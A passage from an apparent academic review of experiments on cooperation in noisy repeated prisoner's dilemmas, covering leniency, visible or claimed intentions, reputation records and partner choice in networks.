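which can never be smaller than the average of q. If half of the players excuse 90 per cent of defections and half excuse 30 per cent, 60 per cent will excuse the first, and 75 per cent of those will excuse the second. Random forgiveness thus predicts that patience holds steady or rises from the first defection to the second, while waiting for evidence predicts that it falls.

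Games with noise are the best place to run this test because accidents regularly interrupt cooperation. Rossetti and Hilbe (2023), in *Direct reciprocity among humans*, point out that such accidents also make strategies easier to tell apart. In Fudenberg and colleagues' noisy games, a partner's action two rounds earlier influenced players' choices. This favours the explanation that players wait for evidence, but a mixture of more and less forgiving players could also make earlier rounds seem to matter.

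The experiments in the table differ in payoffs, length and procedure as well as in the kind of noise, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows.

| Kind of noise | Effect on cooperation | Effect on leniency |
|---|---|---|
| **Switched actions** (Fudenberg and colleagues) | About the same at an error rate of 1/16, lower at 1/8 | Higher than without noise |
| **One signal about both players** (Aoyagi and Fréchette) | Payoffs fall as noise rises | Players seem to react to the latest signal only |
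| **Public or private signals** (Aoyagi and colleagues) | Players cooperate in every treatment | Higher than with perfect monitoring |
| **Less accurate private signals** (Kayaba and colleagues) | Falls from 84.5% to 59.8% | Falls from 56% to 44% of bad signals |
| **Independent instead of correlated errors** (Bao and colleagues) | No difference | Rises from 33% to 79% after a bad signal about the partner alone |
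| **Noisy payoffs** (Evans and Sesmero) | Falls from 68% to 40% | Almost unchanged, at about 15% of perceived defections |
| **Lost coins** (Van Lange and colleagues) | Falls with a strict partner but not with a generous one | Not measured, because a program played the partner |

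## Is doubt about intentions what makes people lenient?

People who overlook a defection in a noisy game may do so because it could have been an accident. If that is their reason, they should become less lenient once they can see what their partner intended. Rand and colleagues tested this by keeping the errors in the game but revealing the intentions.

### Games with visible intentions

The continuation probability was 7/8 and the error rate 1/8, as in Fudenberg and colleagues' Harvard experiment. After each round, players saw both what their partner had chosen and what the partner had actually done. Forty-four people played this version at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 1.5, and 40 played it at 4. The comparison groups played with hidden intentions or without errors. All but one of those groups came from the earlier experiment, so the comparisons are between people who took part in different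 years.

In theory, errors matter much less when intentions are visible, because players can respond to what their partner chose instead of what happened. At a ratio of 1.5, intending to defect gains a player 1.5 points, and mutual cooperation is worth 0.75 points a round more than mutual defection. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's condition, g is therefore 2 and the minimum continuation probability is 2/3, which is below 7/8. So Grim is an equilibrium at this ratio if players apply it to intentions, but not if they can see only actions.

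The table shows what people did in their last four games.

| | Ratio 1.5, hidden | Ratio 1.5, revealed | Ratio 1.5, no errors | Ratio 4, hidden | Ratio 4, revealed | Ratio 4, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation in first round** | 54% | 75% | 73% | 76% | 86% | 83% |
| **Cooperation in all rounds** | 32% | 60% | 49% | 59% | 75% | 78% |
| **Leniency** | 29% | 28% | 15% | 66% | 55% | 42% |
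| **Lenient share of cooperative strategies** | 31% | 38% | 9% | 81% | 59% | 49% |

Revealing intentions raised overall cooperation at both ratios, to about the level of games without errors. At a ratio of 1.5, cooperation nearly doubled. Always Defect earned the most at that ratio when intentions were hidden, but when they were visible it earned 4.1 points a game, compared with 5.5 for tit-for-tat based on intentions.

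### How much leniency was left

When intentions are visible, leniency is measured by how often players kept cooperating after their partner first chose to defect, which excludes accidental defections. At a ratio of 4, leniency was 66 per cent with hidden intentions, 55 per cent with visible ones and 42 per cent without errors. Doubt therefore seems to explain some of the leniency in noisy games but not most of it, since players overlooked a first defection more than half the time even when they knew it was deliberate. The 11-point drop also comes from comparing only 40 people with 90.

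At a ratio of 1.5, leniency was nearly the same whether intentions were hidden (29 per cent) or visible (28 per cent). Players who could not see intentions may have assumed that defections were deliberate, and the earlier calculation from Bayes' rule suggests they had reason to at this ratio. Rand and colleagues point out that visible intentions also made leniency less risky, because more partners were cooperating, and this may have offset the effect of removing doubt.

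People at that ratio were much more patient with defections they knew were accidents. The regression results imply that they cooperated 78 per cent of the time after a partner meant to cooperate but defected by mistake. This figure covers all such rounds, not just first defections.

The estimated strategies also show people responding to intentions. Strategies that ignored actual actions accounted for 77 per cent of players at a ratio of 1.5 and 69 per cent at 4, but these totals include people who always cooperated or always defected, and so ignored intentions too. Without them, a little over half of players at each ratio responded to intentions alone. When a partner's intention and action differed, the player's next choice matched the intention 82 per cent of the time.

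Fewer people used lenient strategies with long memories when they knew what their partner intended. At a ratio of 4, the share fell from 57 to 47 per cent of all players, compared with 16 per cent without errors. Rand and colleagues report a larger change in complexity, with simple strategies rising from 43 to 81 per cent of the cooperative ones. But at this ratio they seem to count versions of Grim that wait for two or three bad rounds as simple. If simple strategies are those that look back at most one round, their estimates imply a rise from 22 to 49 per cent.

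Decision times were consistent with this when the ratio was 4. Players took about 1.8 seconds to choose when intentions were hidden, 1.5 seconds when they were visible and 1.4 seconds when there were no errors. This order did not hold at a ratio of 1.5.

### Tolerant and punitive players

A minority did respond to actual actions, in opposite ways at the two ratios. At a ratio of 4, an estimated 19 per cent of players were tolerant. They retaliated only if their partner had both chosen to defect and actually defected, so they excused an intended defection if an error turned it into cooperation. At a ratio of 1.5, an estimated 15 per cent were punitive. They counted a round against their partner if either the intention or the action was a defection, and they punished after two such rounds in a row.

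The evidence for punitive players is stronger. At 1.5, people cooperated 92 per cent of the time after a partner meant to cooperate and did, and 78 per cent of the time after a partner meant to cooperate but defected by accident. At 4, they cooperated 36 per cent of the time after a partner meant to defect but cooperated by accident, and 28 per cent of the time after a partner meant to defect and did, but this difference was not significant.

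Rand and colleagues suggest two reasons for punishing a known accident. Some people may dislike earning less than their partner, even when nobody is to blame. Others may worry that the partner will expect to be misunderstood and will start defecting. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Neither punitive nor tolerant players earned significantly less than the best strategy.

### Learning and the look of an accident

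First-round cooperation rose from game to game when intentions were visible, about as quickly as in games without errors, but did not rise significantly when intentions were hidden. This supports the view of Fudenberg and colleagues that noise slows learning.

People may judge the same random event differently depending on how it is described. In an online experiment with 96 people, Rand and colleagues told one group that the computer might change a player's choice, and told the other that players chose between two lotteries with the same odds. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated how intentional a bad result was at an average of 2.3 for the changed choice and 3.3 for the lottery. Players may therefore excuse a mishap more easily when it looks like an error than when it looks like a gamble that went wrong.

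### Claiming to have meant well

Outside the laboratory, people can rarely see one another's intentions, but they can make claims about them. Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) studied these claims in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, with 312 people in Nottingham. They used the same continuation probability and error rate, and benefit-to-cost ratios of 1.5 and 2. In half of the sessions, each player sent a message with every choice, either "I chose A" or "I chose B". The partner saw the message and the actual action after making their own choice. Lying carried no direct penalty because only actual actions affected the points.

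If all players told the truth and believed each other's messages, the game would become one with visible intentions. The table shows how far people were from that. A "claimed accident" is a defection accompanied by a message that the player had chosen to cooperate.

| | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended cooperation without messages** | 25% | 33% |
| **Intended cooperation with messages** | 21% | 44% |
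| **Chosen defections that players admitted** | 60% | 61% |
| **Claimed accidents that were real** | 8% | 24% |
| **Cooperation after a good round, then an admitted defection** | 14% | 29% |
| **Cooperation after a good round, then a claimed accident** | 31% | 52% |
| **Cooperation after two claimed accidents in a row** | 7% | 16% |

Most messages were honest (68 per cent at 1.5 and 78 per cent at 2), although more than nine in ten players lied at least once. In nearly all the lies, a player who had chosen to defect claimed to have cooperated. People were least honest when the benefit of the doubt was worth most, admitting the first defection they chose in a game less than half the time.

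Claimed accidents were therefore usually false, even though most messages were true. At a ratio of 2, players chose to cooperate and said so in 44 of every 100 decisions, and chance turned about 5.5 of these into defections. In about 22 others, they chose to defect but claimed to have cooperated, and about 19 of these came out as defections. So fewer than one in four claimed accidents were real. At 1.5, fewer people cooperated and more lied, so the claim was almost worthless as evidence of an accident.

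Players still gave some weight to the excuse. After a good round, they were more patient with a claimed accident than with an admitted defection, by 23 percentage points at a ratio of 2 and by 17 at 1.5. They showed very little patience with a second claimed accident in a row. When a partner's message and action differed, players' next choices matched the message only 34 per cent of the time, whereas players who could see real intentions followed them in 82 per cent of such cases.

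At a ratio of 2, patience fell from 52 per cent after the first claimed accident to 16 per cent after the second, which also suggests that people wait for evidence instead of forgiving at random. This isn't a clean test, because the 16 per cent includes players who had already started punishing after the first defection.

### When messages helped

At a ratio of 2, messages raised first-round cooperation from 47 to 60 per cent, and people who usually opened with honest cooperation earned more than the others (0.95 points a round against 0.85). At 1.5, messages lowered first-round cooperation from 39 to 28 per cent, but this drop was only marginally significant (p = 0.063), and the drop over all rounds was not significant. The people who did best at 1.5 usually opened by defecting and claiming to have cooperated. They earned 0.43 points a round, against 0.24 for everyone else.

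Arechar and colleagues suggest that messages helped at the higher ratio because cooperation was already in players' interest if enough others cooperated, so the messages made it less risky to try. At 1.5, players had little reason to believe a partner's good intentions, and the messages may have made them more suspicious. Visible intentions, by contrast, raised overall cooperation at 1.5 by 28 percentage points. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because the Nottingham players were less cooperative than the Harvard players to begin with. Without messages, 47 per cent cooperated in the first round at a ratio of 2, against 75 per cent at Harvard.

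### Free conversation

In *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) let players chat freely under perfect, public or private monitoring, so players could say much more than a two-option message allows. The figures here come from an earlier version, Dvorak and Fehrler (2018), which covers 458 people at the University of Konstanz. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.8, and a signal of each player's action was wrong 10 per cent of the time. These errors affected payoffs under all three kinds of monitoring, but under perfect monitoring players could also see what their partner had chosen. Some pairs could not chat, some chatted for two minutes before the first round only, and some chatted then and for 40 seconds before each later round.

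The table shows how often players who had cooperated did so again after their partner defected (under perfect monitoring) or after a bad signal about their partner (under the other two types of monitoring). It covers the last three of seven games.

| Monitoring | No chat | Chat before round one | Chat before every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Perfect** | 26% | 56% | 57% |
| **Public** | 43% | 68% | 79% |
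| **Private** | 43% | 59% | 73% |

Without chat, patience was 17 percentage points higher after a signal that might be wrong than after a defection players knew to be deliberate. This is further evidence that doubt makes people more lenient. With chat, the perfect-monitoring figures are imprecise because deliberate defections were rare.

But seeing their partner's choices did not make people cooperate more in this experiment. Without chat, cooperation was about equally low under all three kinds of monitoring, and at most 43 per cent of players cooperated in the first round of the last three games. By one measure, perfect monitoring should have made cooperation much less risky. Playing Grim does as well as always defecting if 40 per cent of partners play Grim under perfect monitoring, compared with about 76 per cent under the other two kinds. Showing players what their partner did may not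 help when they doubt that the partner will cooperate at all.

Chatting before the first round largely removed that second kind of doubt. Almost every pair discussed cooperating, and in the last three games more than 90 per cent of players opened with cooperation. But few pairs agreed on what to do after a bad signal. When pairs chatted only at the start, cooperation fell over eleven rounds by 10 percentage points under perfect monitoring, 31 under public monitoring and 35 under private monitoring. When they could chat before every round, it did not fall under perfect monitoring, and it fell by 8 points under public monitoring and less than 1 point under private monitoring. Dvorak and Fehrler conclude that an initial conversation is enough when players can see each other's choices, but that they need to keep talking when they are unsure what has happened.

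Their online appendix shows what players wrote after the first bad signal in a game that had gone well. Players let their partner know about it in 64 per cent of cases under private monitoring and 48 per cent under public monitoring, sometimes only by complaining. They rarely blamed chance explicitly. Few threatened punishment, and many proposed to keep cooperating.

Excuses were far more reliable here than in Nottingham. When players claimed to have cooperated after their action produced a bad signal, the claim was true 75 per cent of the time under private monitoring and 84 per cent under public monitoring. One reason is that almost everyone in the chat treatments was cooperating, so most bad signals were accidents. Players therefore have more reason to believe an excuse in a group where few people defect.

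### Could leniency just be kindness?

Some people may overlook defections because they care about their partner's earnings. Suppose a player values each point the partner earns at a fraction *a* of a point of their own. Even in a single round, this player does better by cooperating if *a* × b is greater than c, or

a > c/b

The fraction must exceed two-thirds when the ratio is 1.5, but only a quarter when it is 4. This sort of kindness therefore predicts more leniency at higher ratios, as self-interest does, so the rise in leniency with the ratio can't show which of them causes it.

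Unconditional kindness does not explain why leniency depends on doubt. A player who simply cares about the partner's points has the same reason to cooperate whether a defection was deliberate or accidental. Yet at a ratio of 4, leniency was highest when intentions were hidden, and in Konstanz, players without chat were more patient with unreliable signals than with certain defections.

In the Harvard sessions, people who gave more in the dictator game were no more lenient, which is more direct evidence against general generosity as the explanation for leniency. But the game measures giving to someone who has done nothing, and some players may be kind only to people who seem to mean well. People also played it after the repeated game, so their experiences with earlier partners may have affected how much they gave.

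Kindness that depends on intentions is harder to rule out. Rand and colleagues accept that players may try to infer intentions either because it earns them more or because they care what their partner meant. They cite an experiment by Gary Charness and David Levine in which people could reward someone they would not meet again, with nothing to gain by doing so. When the other person's intention was good, 59 per cent gave a reward if the result was also good, and 28 per cent did if it was bad. Rand and colleagues suggest that people carry over a habit that benefits them in repeated relationships.

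In the repeated games, responding to intentions was also profitable, so self-interest and this kind of kindness predict much the same behaviour. Their predictions differ most at a ratio of 1.5 with hidden intentions, where cooperation loses money. In Nottingham, without messages, 19 of 78 players at that ratio cooperated in the first round of at least three-quarters of their games. They earned 0.21 points a round, compared with 0.39 for habitual defectors. Kindness could explain their choices, but so could a mistaken belief that others would cooperate. The dictator-game results are weaker evidence against kindness here, because the finding that generous people did not cooperate more applies only to ratios of 2 and above.

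## Should a stranger with a bad record get the benefit of the doubt?

Nearly every experiment so far kept the same two people together for a whole game, so patience could save a relationship worth several points a round. Players who meet somebody new each round have no such relationship to save, and they know the new partner only by a record of past actions, which may include accidental defections. In the game where a cooperator gives up 2 points to give the partner 8, cooperating with a stranger loses 2 points even if the stranger is honest, because the two will not meet again. The only selfish reason to cooperate is that the next stranger will see it on the player's own record. Researchers call this indirect reciprocity, and they usually say "helping" and "refusing" instead of "cooperating" and "defecting".

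### How one accident spreads

The simplest kind of record counts acts. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes Nowak and Sigmund's version, called image scoring. A player gains one point for helping and loses one for refusing, and others help only players whose score is positive.

Suppose Ann means to help Ben but refuses by accident. In the next round, Cara sees the refusal on Ann's record and refuses her. Cara has followed the rule, but her record now shows a refusal too, so Dev refuses her, and Dev's record then shows one as well. Ann's accident can go on to damage more records in the same way.

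Cara also had no selfish reason to punish Ann, because helping Ann would have improved Cara's score and refusing lowered it. This is why Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020) object in *Indirect reciprocity with simple records* that image scoring doesn't give players robust incentives.

### Judging the reason as well as the act

One remedy is to excuse refusals that punish somebody. Sugden's idea of standing, also used in contrite tit-for-tat, applies this rule to a whole population. Ann loses her good standing by refusing Ben, but Cara keeps hers after refusing Ann, because Ann was in bad standing, so the chain of refusals stops there.

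*Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) proposes a stricter norm, under which a player who helps a bad partner gets a bad reputation. The table compares how the three rules affect a player's reputation.

| What the player does | Image scoring | Standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Helps a good partner** | Better | Good | Good |
| **Refuses a good partner** | Worse | Bad | Bad |
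| **Helps a bad partner** | Better | Good | Bad |
| **Refuses a bad partner** | Worse | No harm | Good |

Under the standing rule, Cara can give Ann the benefit of the doubt without risking her own reputation, but she would lose her good reputation by doing so under stern judging. Under either rule, Ann only has to help the next good partner she meets to regain a good reputation.

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa examined every rule that labels a player good or bad from the player's act, the player's current label and the partner's label. According to Gaudeul, Keser and Müller (2019), in *The Evolution of Morals under Indirect Reciprocity*, they found eight that can maintain a high level of cooperation. Under all eight, a player who refuses to help a good partner is labelled bad, while a good player who refuses to help a bad partner stays good. The rules differ mostly in how they label someone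 who helps a bad partner, so the theory leaves open whether leniency towards a stranger with a bad record should count as good or bad.

Gaudeul and colleagues also calculate how much error such cooperation can survive. In their model, players see what a partner did last time and what that partner's own partner had done before. Intended help fails with probability η, and players misread a record with the same probability. Some cooperation can be stable if

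c/b < (3 − 10η + 8η²) / (6 − 4η)

Without errors, the cost of helping must be less than half the benefit. At an error rate of 1/8, it must be less than about a third, which the game with b = 8 and c = 2 satisfies. Errors narrow the range because players who refuse bad partners also punish unlucky cooperators.

A more practical difficulty is that Dev has to know why Cara refused Ann. For that he needs to know Ann's standing, which depends on Ben's. If Dev mistakenly thinks Ann was in good standing, he will condemn Cara. For this reason, Clark and colleagues do not consider standing models informationally robust. Contrite tit-for-tat has the same weakness when two partners disagree about who offended first.

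### Records that leave out the reason

Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, show that a record can show why a player defected without a long chain of histories, as long as it lists what the player and each partner did. In their construction, both players defect whenever either is in bad standing. Cara's punishment of Ann is therefore recorded as mutual defection, while cheating is recorded as defection against a cooperator. Players in bad standing can eventually return to good standing, which gives them a reason to behave. The result holds for long-lived players and records with few errors. More frequent accidents would make cheating harder to tell from punishment, since a victim who defects by mistake makes the cheating look like mutual defection.

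Records that list only a player's own acts are much weaker, because a justified defection damages the record as much as an unjustified one. In the game with b = 8 and c = 2, defecting gains a player 2 points whether the partner cooperates or defects. If the damage to the player's record is also the same in both cases, anyone who strictly prefers to cooperate with good partners also strictly prefers to cooperate with bad ones. Players then treat good and bad records alike, so a good record brings no benefit and everybody defects.

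This changes if cooperating with a defector loses 10 points instead of 2. Defecting then gains 2 points against a cooperator and 10 against a defector, so a recorded defection that reduces future earnings by 5 points deters defecting against cooperators but not against defectors. Economists call it strategic complementarity when defecting gains more against a defector than against a cooperator. Clark and colleagues find that, if players must have a definite preference for what they do and partners never settle on an outcome that is needlessly bad for both, records of a player's own acts can support full cooperation only in games with strategic complementarity. The complementarity must also be strong, or the gain from defecting against a cooperator must be small.

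*Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019), an earlier version of the 2020 paper, connects such games with tolerant trigger strategies, in which two players cooperate as long as both records show fewer than a fixed number of defections. The tolerance is necessary because even players who mean to follow the rule collect defections, some by accident and some by punishing others. The 2021 paper finds that when complementarity is strong but cheating is also very tempting, some players must have records that lead them to cooperate with everyone, including known defectors. These "supercooperators" prevent too many players from ending up in permanent bad standing.

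### How many defections are too many?

A small calculation shows the limits of tolerance. Suppose the error rate is 1/8, and newcomers with clean records replace one player in eight after each round. Nobody intends to cheat, but once a player's record shows K defections, partners shun that player for good, meaning both intend to defect whenever they meet.

Let x be the share of players whom others shun, and s the chance that a player in good standing adds a defection to the record in a given round. The chance of adding another one before leaving is 7s/(1 + 7s), so

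x = (7s / (1 + 7s))^K

If defections against shunned partners don't count on a player's record, s is (1 − x)/8. If every defection counts, s is (1 − x)/8 + 7x/8, because players then also damage their records by shunning others.

Good standing is worth 4.5 points (5.25 minus 0.75) in each round with a partner who is also in good standing. To deter cheating in this game, a recorded defection must reduce future earnings by at least 2.3 points, as calculated earlier. The last column gives the loss from a first recorded defection when justified defections don't count against a player.

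| Others shun a player after | Share shunned, justified defections excused | Share shunned, every defection counted | Future points lost by a first defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 defection** | 36% | 84% | 14.8 |
| **2 defections** | 18% | 66% | 7.2 |
| **3 defections** | 9% | 44% | 3.6 |
| **4 defections** | 4% | 16% | 1.8 |

With no tolerance, more than a third of these well-meaning players end up as outcasts. Tolerating two defections reduces this to 9 per cent and still deters cheating. Tolerating three does not, because every newcomer would gain by cheating once and then behaving well. If the partner gains only 3 points from cooperation instead of 8, even one tolerated defection is too many, because the first defection then loses a player only 1.2 points, compared with 2.5 points when there is no second chance.

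Contagion causes the gap between the two middle columns. At a limit of three defections, counting every defection raises the share of outcasts from 9 to 44 per cent, although accidents are no more common. The column that counts every defection also assumes that people keep shunning outcasts even though this damages their own records, which selfish players in this game would have no definite reason to do.

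### Looking at more than one act

Players can also avoid the incentive problem if they are exactly indifferent about punishing, as in *Observations on Cooperation* by Yuval Heller and Erik Mohlin. A single observed defection can leave players indifferent, so they punish some strangers with one defection and not others. They always punish strangers with two or more. Clark and colleagues point out that this equilibrium requires completely patient players. It also requires indifferent players to punish in the right proportion of cases.

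Observers also agree more often when they look at several acts. Suppose two observers each see one randomly chosen act by a well-meaning player, and the error rate is 1/8. Each has a 12.5 per cent chance of taking the player for a defector, and they disagree 22 per cent of the time. If each sees three acts and condemns the player only if at least two were defections, the chance of a wrong judgement falls to 4.3 per cent and the rate of disagreement to 8 per cent. Agreement matters for standing because observers who disagree about Ann will also disagree about whether Cara was right to refuse her. The drawback is that a player who cheats in every third round would usually pass.

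### Do people ask why a stranger refused?

Gary Bolton, Elena Katok and Axel Ockenfels tested short records in *Cooperation among Strangers with Limited Information about Reputation* (2005). Some players learned what their new partner had done last time and how that partner's previous partner had behaved before that. *Revealed Reputations in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Cox, Jones and colleagues, 2015) summarises the main result as players cooperating more when they had more of this information.

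Gaudeul and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 168 people in Göttingen, in groups of twelve, and recalculated the earlier results for comparison. Nobody met the same partner twice. The table shows how often people helped strangers with different records.

| The stranger's last act | Göttingen, cost 1/5 of benefit | Göttingen, cost 2/5 | Bolton and colleagues, cost 1/5 | Bolton and colleagues, cost 3/5 |
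|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Helped someone who had helped** | 86% | 82% | 91% | 66% |
| **Helped someone who had refused** | 85% | 69% | 77% | 50% |
| **Refused someone who had helped** | 47% | 47% | 50% | 26% |
| **Refused someone who had refused** | 49% | 40% | 71% | 31% |

If people judged by standing, they would help those in the last row much more often than those in the row above it, but in Göttingen they did not. The 71 per cent in the older experiment fits the theory better, but it is based on only seven decisions.

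Gaudeul and colleagues also asked people what they would do for each of the four records. In the last round, 48 of the 168 would have helped everybody, and 46 would have refused to help anyone who had refused, whatever the reason. Only 16 would have refused just those who had refused without justification, while 19 would have done the reverse, punishing justified refusals and excusing unjustified ones. These four patterns account for about three-quarters of the players, and Gaudeul and colleagues count them all as support for their theory, which predicts a mixture of them. But the result is poor evidence that people excuse justified refusals.

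The records in both experiments were exact, so every recorded refusal was deliberate. People in Göttingen still helped such strangers 40 to 49 per cent of the time, so they can't have been giving them the benefit of the doubt about an accident. To measure how much doubt increases helping, researchers would have to run the same game with a known chance that a recorded refusal was a mistake.

### Long histories of play

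Cox and colleagues showed people much longer records. Their 264 participants at Ohio State University played ten-round games in which one player moved first and the other replied. After five games, they learned they would play five more against new opponents. In one treatment, both players could see everything the other had done in the first five games, and how those earlier opponents had played. In the other, only the second mover saw the first mover's history. Players had not known that anyone would see their histories, so they had no reason to behave well for the sake of the record.

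First movers cooperated in 60.9 per cent of rounds when they could see the second mover's history and in 53.4 per cent when they could not, though the difference is only marginally significant (p = 0.063 in a one-sided test). The standard theory of reputation predicts instead that a revealing history should destroy trust. In a game with a known last round, a selfish second mover can profit from pretending to be a loyal reciprocator, and the history exposes the pretence.

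Cox and colleagues conclude that bad histories did not reduce trust, but this is an average of opposite reactions. First movers who had been trusting in the first five games cooperated much less when they saw that a partner had usually defected. Those who had been distrustful cooperated slightly more with such partners than distrustful players who saw no history did. When histories were visible, 73 per cent of the distrustful players became trusting, compared with 32 per cent when they were not.

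Cox and colleagues suggest that pessimists had expected almost no cooperation, so even a poor history showed more than they had expected. This resembles the finding in *Why So Cynical?* that people become less distrustful after learning how those they had avoided would have behaved. The pessimists weren't excusing suspected accidents, since the histories contained no errors. Partners also stayed together for ten rounds, so a first mover could try cooperating once and stop if it failed, which is safer than helping a stranger they will never see again.

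### Records that partners write

Outside the laboratory, a stranger's record often comes from people who have dealt with them, and who may leave things out or get them wrong. Nesterov studied both problems in *Experimental investigations on information transmission and cooperation in an indefinitely repeated dilemma* (2023). In an experiment with 360 students at York, also reported in Kamei and Nesterov's *Endogenous monitoring through voluntary reporting in an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (2024), players in groups of eight met a random member of their group each round. They could then report what that person had done. Reports were always true, so the records had gaps but no errors.

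When reporting was free, players reported more than 70 per cent of the time. They cooperated in 50 per cent of rounds when only the next partner saw the report and 58 per cent when all later partners did, compared with 35 per cent without reports. When a report cost one point, a fifteenth of each player's gain from mutual cooperation, they reported less than 30 per cent of the time. With costly reports that stayed on the record, cooperators reported 56 per cent of the defectors they met and 39 per cent of the cooperators. If such players wrote the record of someone who defects by accident in one round out of eight, about 17 per cent of the entries would be defections instead of 12.5 per cent, so a fair reader should allow for this bias toward bad news.

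Players who read their partners' records were fairly tolerant. Where lasting records were available, Nesterov estimates that 30 per cent of players based their action on the partner's record when reports cost a point, and 46 per cent when they were free. The most common rule was to cooperate with anyone who had cooperated at least half of the time. Between 3 and 6 per cent of players required a spotless record. Every reported defection was deliberate, so this tolerance again goes beyond excusing accidents. A player could exploit it by defecting in almost half of all rounds.

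Nesterov's other experiment, with 150 students at Durham, comes closest to a record with errors. Players in groups of six could pay to give their partner between one and five stars, and in one treatment they could add a comment. Cooperation was 31 per cent without ratings, 52 per cent with stars and 69 per cent with stars and comments.

Stars could mislead, since nothing obliged people to rate fairly. Defectors gave one star to 12 per cent of the cooperators they rated, while cooperators gave one star to fewer than 1 per cent. Overall, about 3 per cent of ratings for cooperation were one star, and about 4 per cent of ratings for defection were five stars. Comments were more reliable, and every claim in them that a partner had defected was true.

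Each extra star in a partner's average raised the chance that a reader would cooperate by about 10 percentage points. The experiment cannot show whether readers allowed for unfair ratings, because Nesterov did not vary how often ratings were wrong or tell players how reliable the ratings were. Misleading ratings were also so rare that readers had little reason to doubt a bad average.

Kamei, Kobayashi and Tse (2021), in *Observability of Partners' Past Play and Cooperation*, found that information about reputation may not improve cooperation by itself, and they estimate that some players always defect. Outside the laboratory, however, van Apeldoorn and Schram (2016), in *Indirect Reciprocity; A Field Experiment*, found that members of a website where people offer each other free services were more likely to have their requests granted if their profiles showed a history of serving others.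 They created the profiles and varied only that history. Their study compares a good record with the lack of one, so it doesn't show how members would treat somebody whose record contains a refusal that may have been a misunderstanding.

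## What happens when people with doubtful records can be dropped as partners?

People who meet strangers at random can punish a bad record only by refusing to help. If they can choose their partners, they can also avoid people with bad records, and cooperators may end up dealing mainly with one another. Gallo (2019), in *Cooperation in networks*, gives this as the main reason networks sustain cooperation. In an experiment he ran with Chang Yan, players could see everybody's recent actions and who was linked to whom. The players formed separate communities, and members of the largest cooperated 37 per cent more than members of the next largest and removed more links.

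Those records were exact. Gallo and colleagues tested whether cooperators can still find one another when records contain accidents.

### The experiment

The players were 384 undergraduates at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, divided into 32 groups of twelve. Each group played at least 25 rounds, after which the game had a 50 per cent chance of ending in each round. In round one, every player was linked to the other eleven in their group. Every later round had three stages.

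1. The computer picked some pairs at random. If the two had a link, either could remove it without the other's consent. If they had none, either could propose one.
2. A player who had not proposed a link but had received a proposal could accept or reject it.
3. Each player chose one action, which applied to all of that player's partners.

The table shows the points from each link. Two players without a link earned nothing from each other.

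| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 each | player −5, partner 5 |
| **Player defects** | player 5, partner −5 | −3 each |

These are the payoffs of the Harvard game with a benefit-to-cost ratio of 4, with 3 points subtracted from each payoff so that mutual defection is worse than having no link. Gallo and colleagues chose these numbers so that a link between two cooperators adds to the group's total points, a link between two defectors reduces it, and a link between a cooperator and a defector leaves it unchanged. In some earlier experiments, players lost little or nothing by linking to a defector, so they linked to almost everyone.

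Half of the groups played with a 15 per cent error rate and, as at Harvard, players learned only about their own errors. Each player saw the last five actions of every other group member, linked or not. In the slow treatments, 6 of the 66 possible pairs (9 per cent) could change their link each round, and in the fast treatments 33 pairs (50 per cent) could. The two error rates and two speeds made four treatments of eight groups each.

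To pay the players, Gallo and colleagues drew six rounds at random and, for each round, two of the other eleven group members. Players received the points they had earned with those two members, and nothing for a member they had no link to. Paying only for existing links would have rewarded players for keeping a single good partner.

### When is a partner worth keeping?

Without errors, a player who cooperates gains 3 points a round from a link to a cooperator and loses 5 from a link to a defector, so the link is worth keeping if the chance that the partner is a defector is below 3/8, or 37.5 per cent. A player who can leave therefore has reason to be less patient than one in a fixed pair with the same cost and benefit, where the cut-off was 75 per cent. In a fixed pair, a player who gave up on the partner could only defect and settle for the payoff from mutual defection.

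Players who defect can be less choosy about partners. They gain 5 points from a cooperator and lose 3 to a defector, so their cut-off is a 62.5 per cent chance that the partner is a defector. Errors reduce all expected payoffs by 30 per cent, which leaves both cut-offs unchanged.

Under these payoffs, leaving a defector also harms cooperators much less than retaliating does. Suppose a cooperator has seven partners, one of whom defects. Dropping the defector raises the cooperator's earnings from 13 to 18 points a round and takes 5 points from the defector. Retaliating takes 8 points from the defector and 8 from each of the six cooperators.

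Errors make it harder to retaliate only against people who meant to defect. If all seven partners mean to cooperate but chance switches 15 per cent of actions, at least one of them will defect by accident in 68 per cent of rounds. A player who retaliated against every defection would therefore defect in most rounds, even if everyone in the group meant to cooperate.

### Cooperation and earnings

Gallo and colleagues define the cooperation rate as the number of linked pairs in which both players intended to cooperate, divided by 66. Because the rate is based on intentions, accidents do not lower it directly, but removing a link between cooperators does. Welfare is the total points a group earned in a round. The averages cover rounds 2 to 21, because cooperation dropped steeply towards the end of the game.

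The last three rows of the table are estimates worked out from the cooperation rate, welfare and number of links.

| | Slow, no errors | Slow, errors | Fast, no errors | Fast, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation rate** | 0.255 | 0.144 | 0.285 | 0.198 |
| **Welfare** | 56.3 | −20.3 | 96.1 | 21.0 |
| **Links per player** | 7.5 | 7.3 | 6.2 | 6.7 |
| **Links where both meant to cooperate** | 16.8 | 9.5 | 18.8 | 13.1 |
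| **Links where one did** | 20.6 | 19.9 | 15.5 | 19.2 |
| **Links where neither did** | 7.4 | 14.3 | 2.8 | 8.1 |

Errors significantly reduced both cooperation (p = 0.003 in the slow treatment and 0.024 in the fast one) and welfare (p = 0.017 and 0.028). In the slow treatment with errors, the average group lost points, and its members would have earned more if they had all removed every link.

The accidents themselves cause some of the loss in welfare. If the fast groups had behaved as they did without errors, accidents would have cut their welfare from 96 to 67 points. But it fell to 21, so changes in behaviour account for roughly 46 of the 75 points lost. In the slow groups, they account for about 60 of 77.

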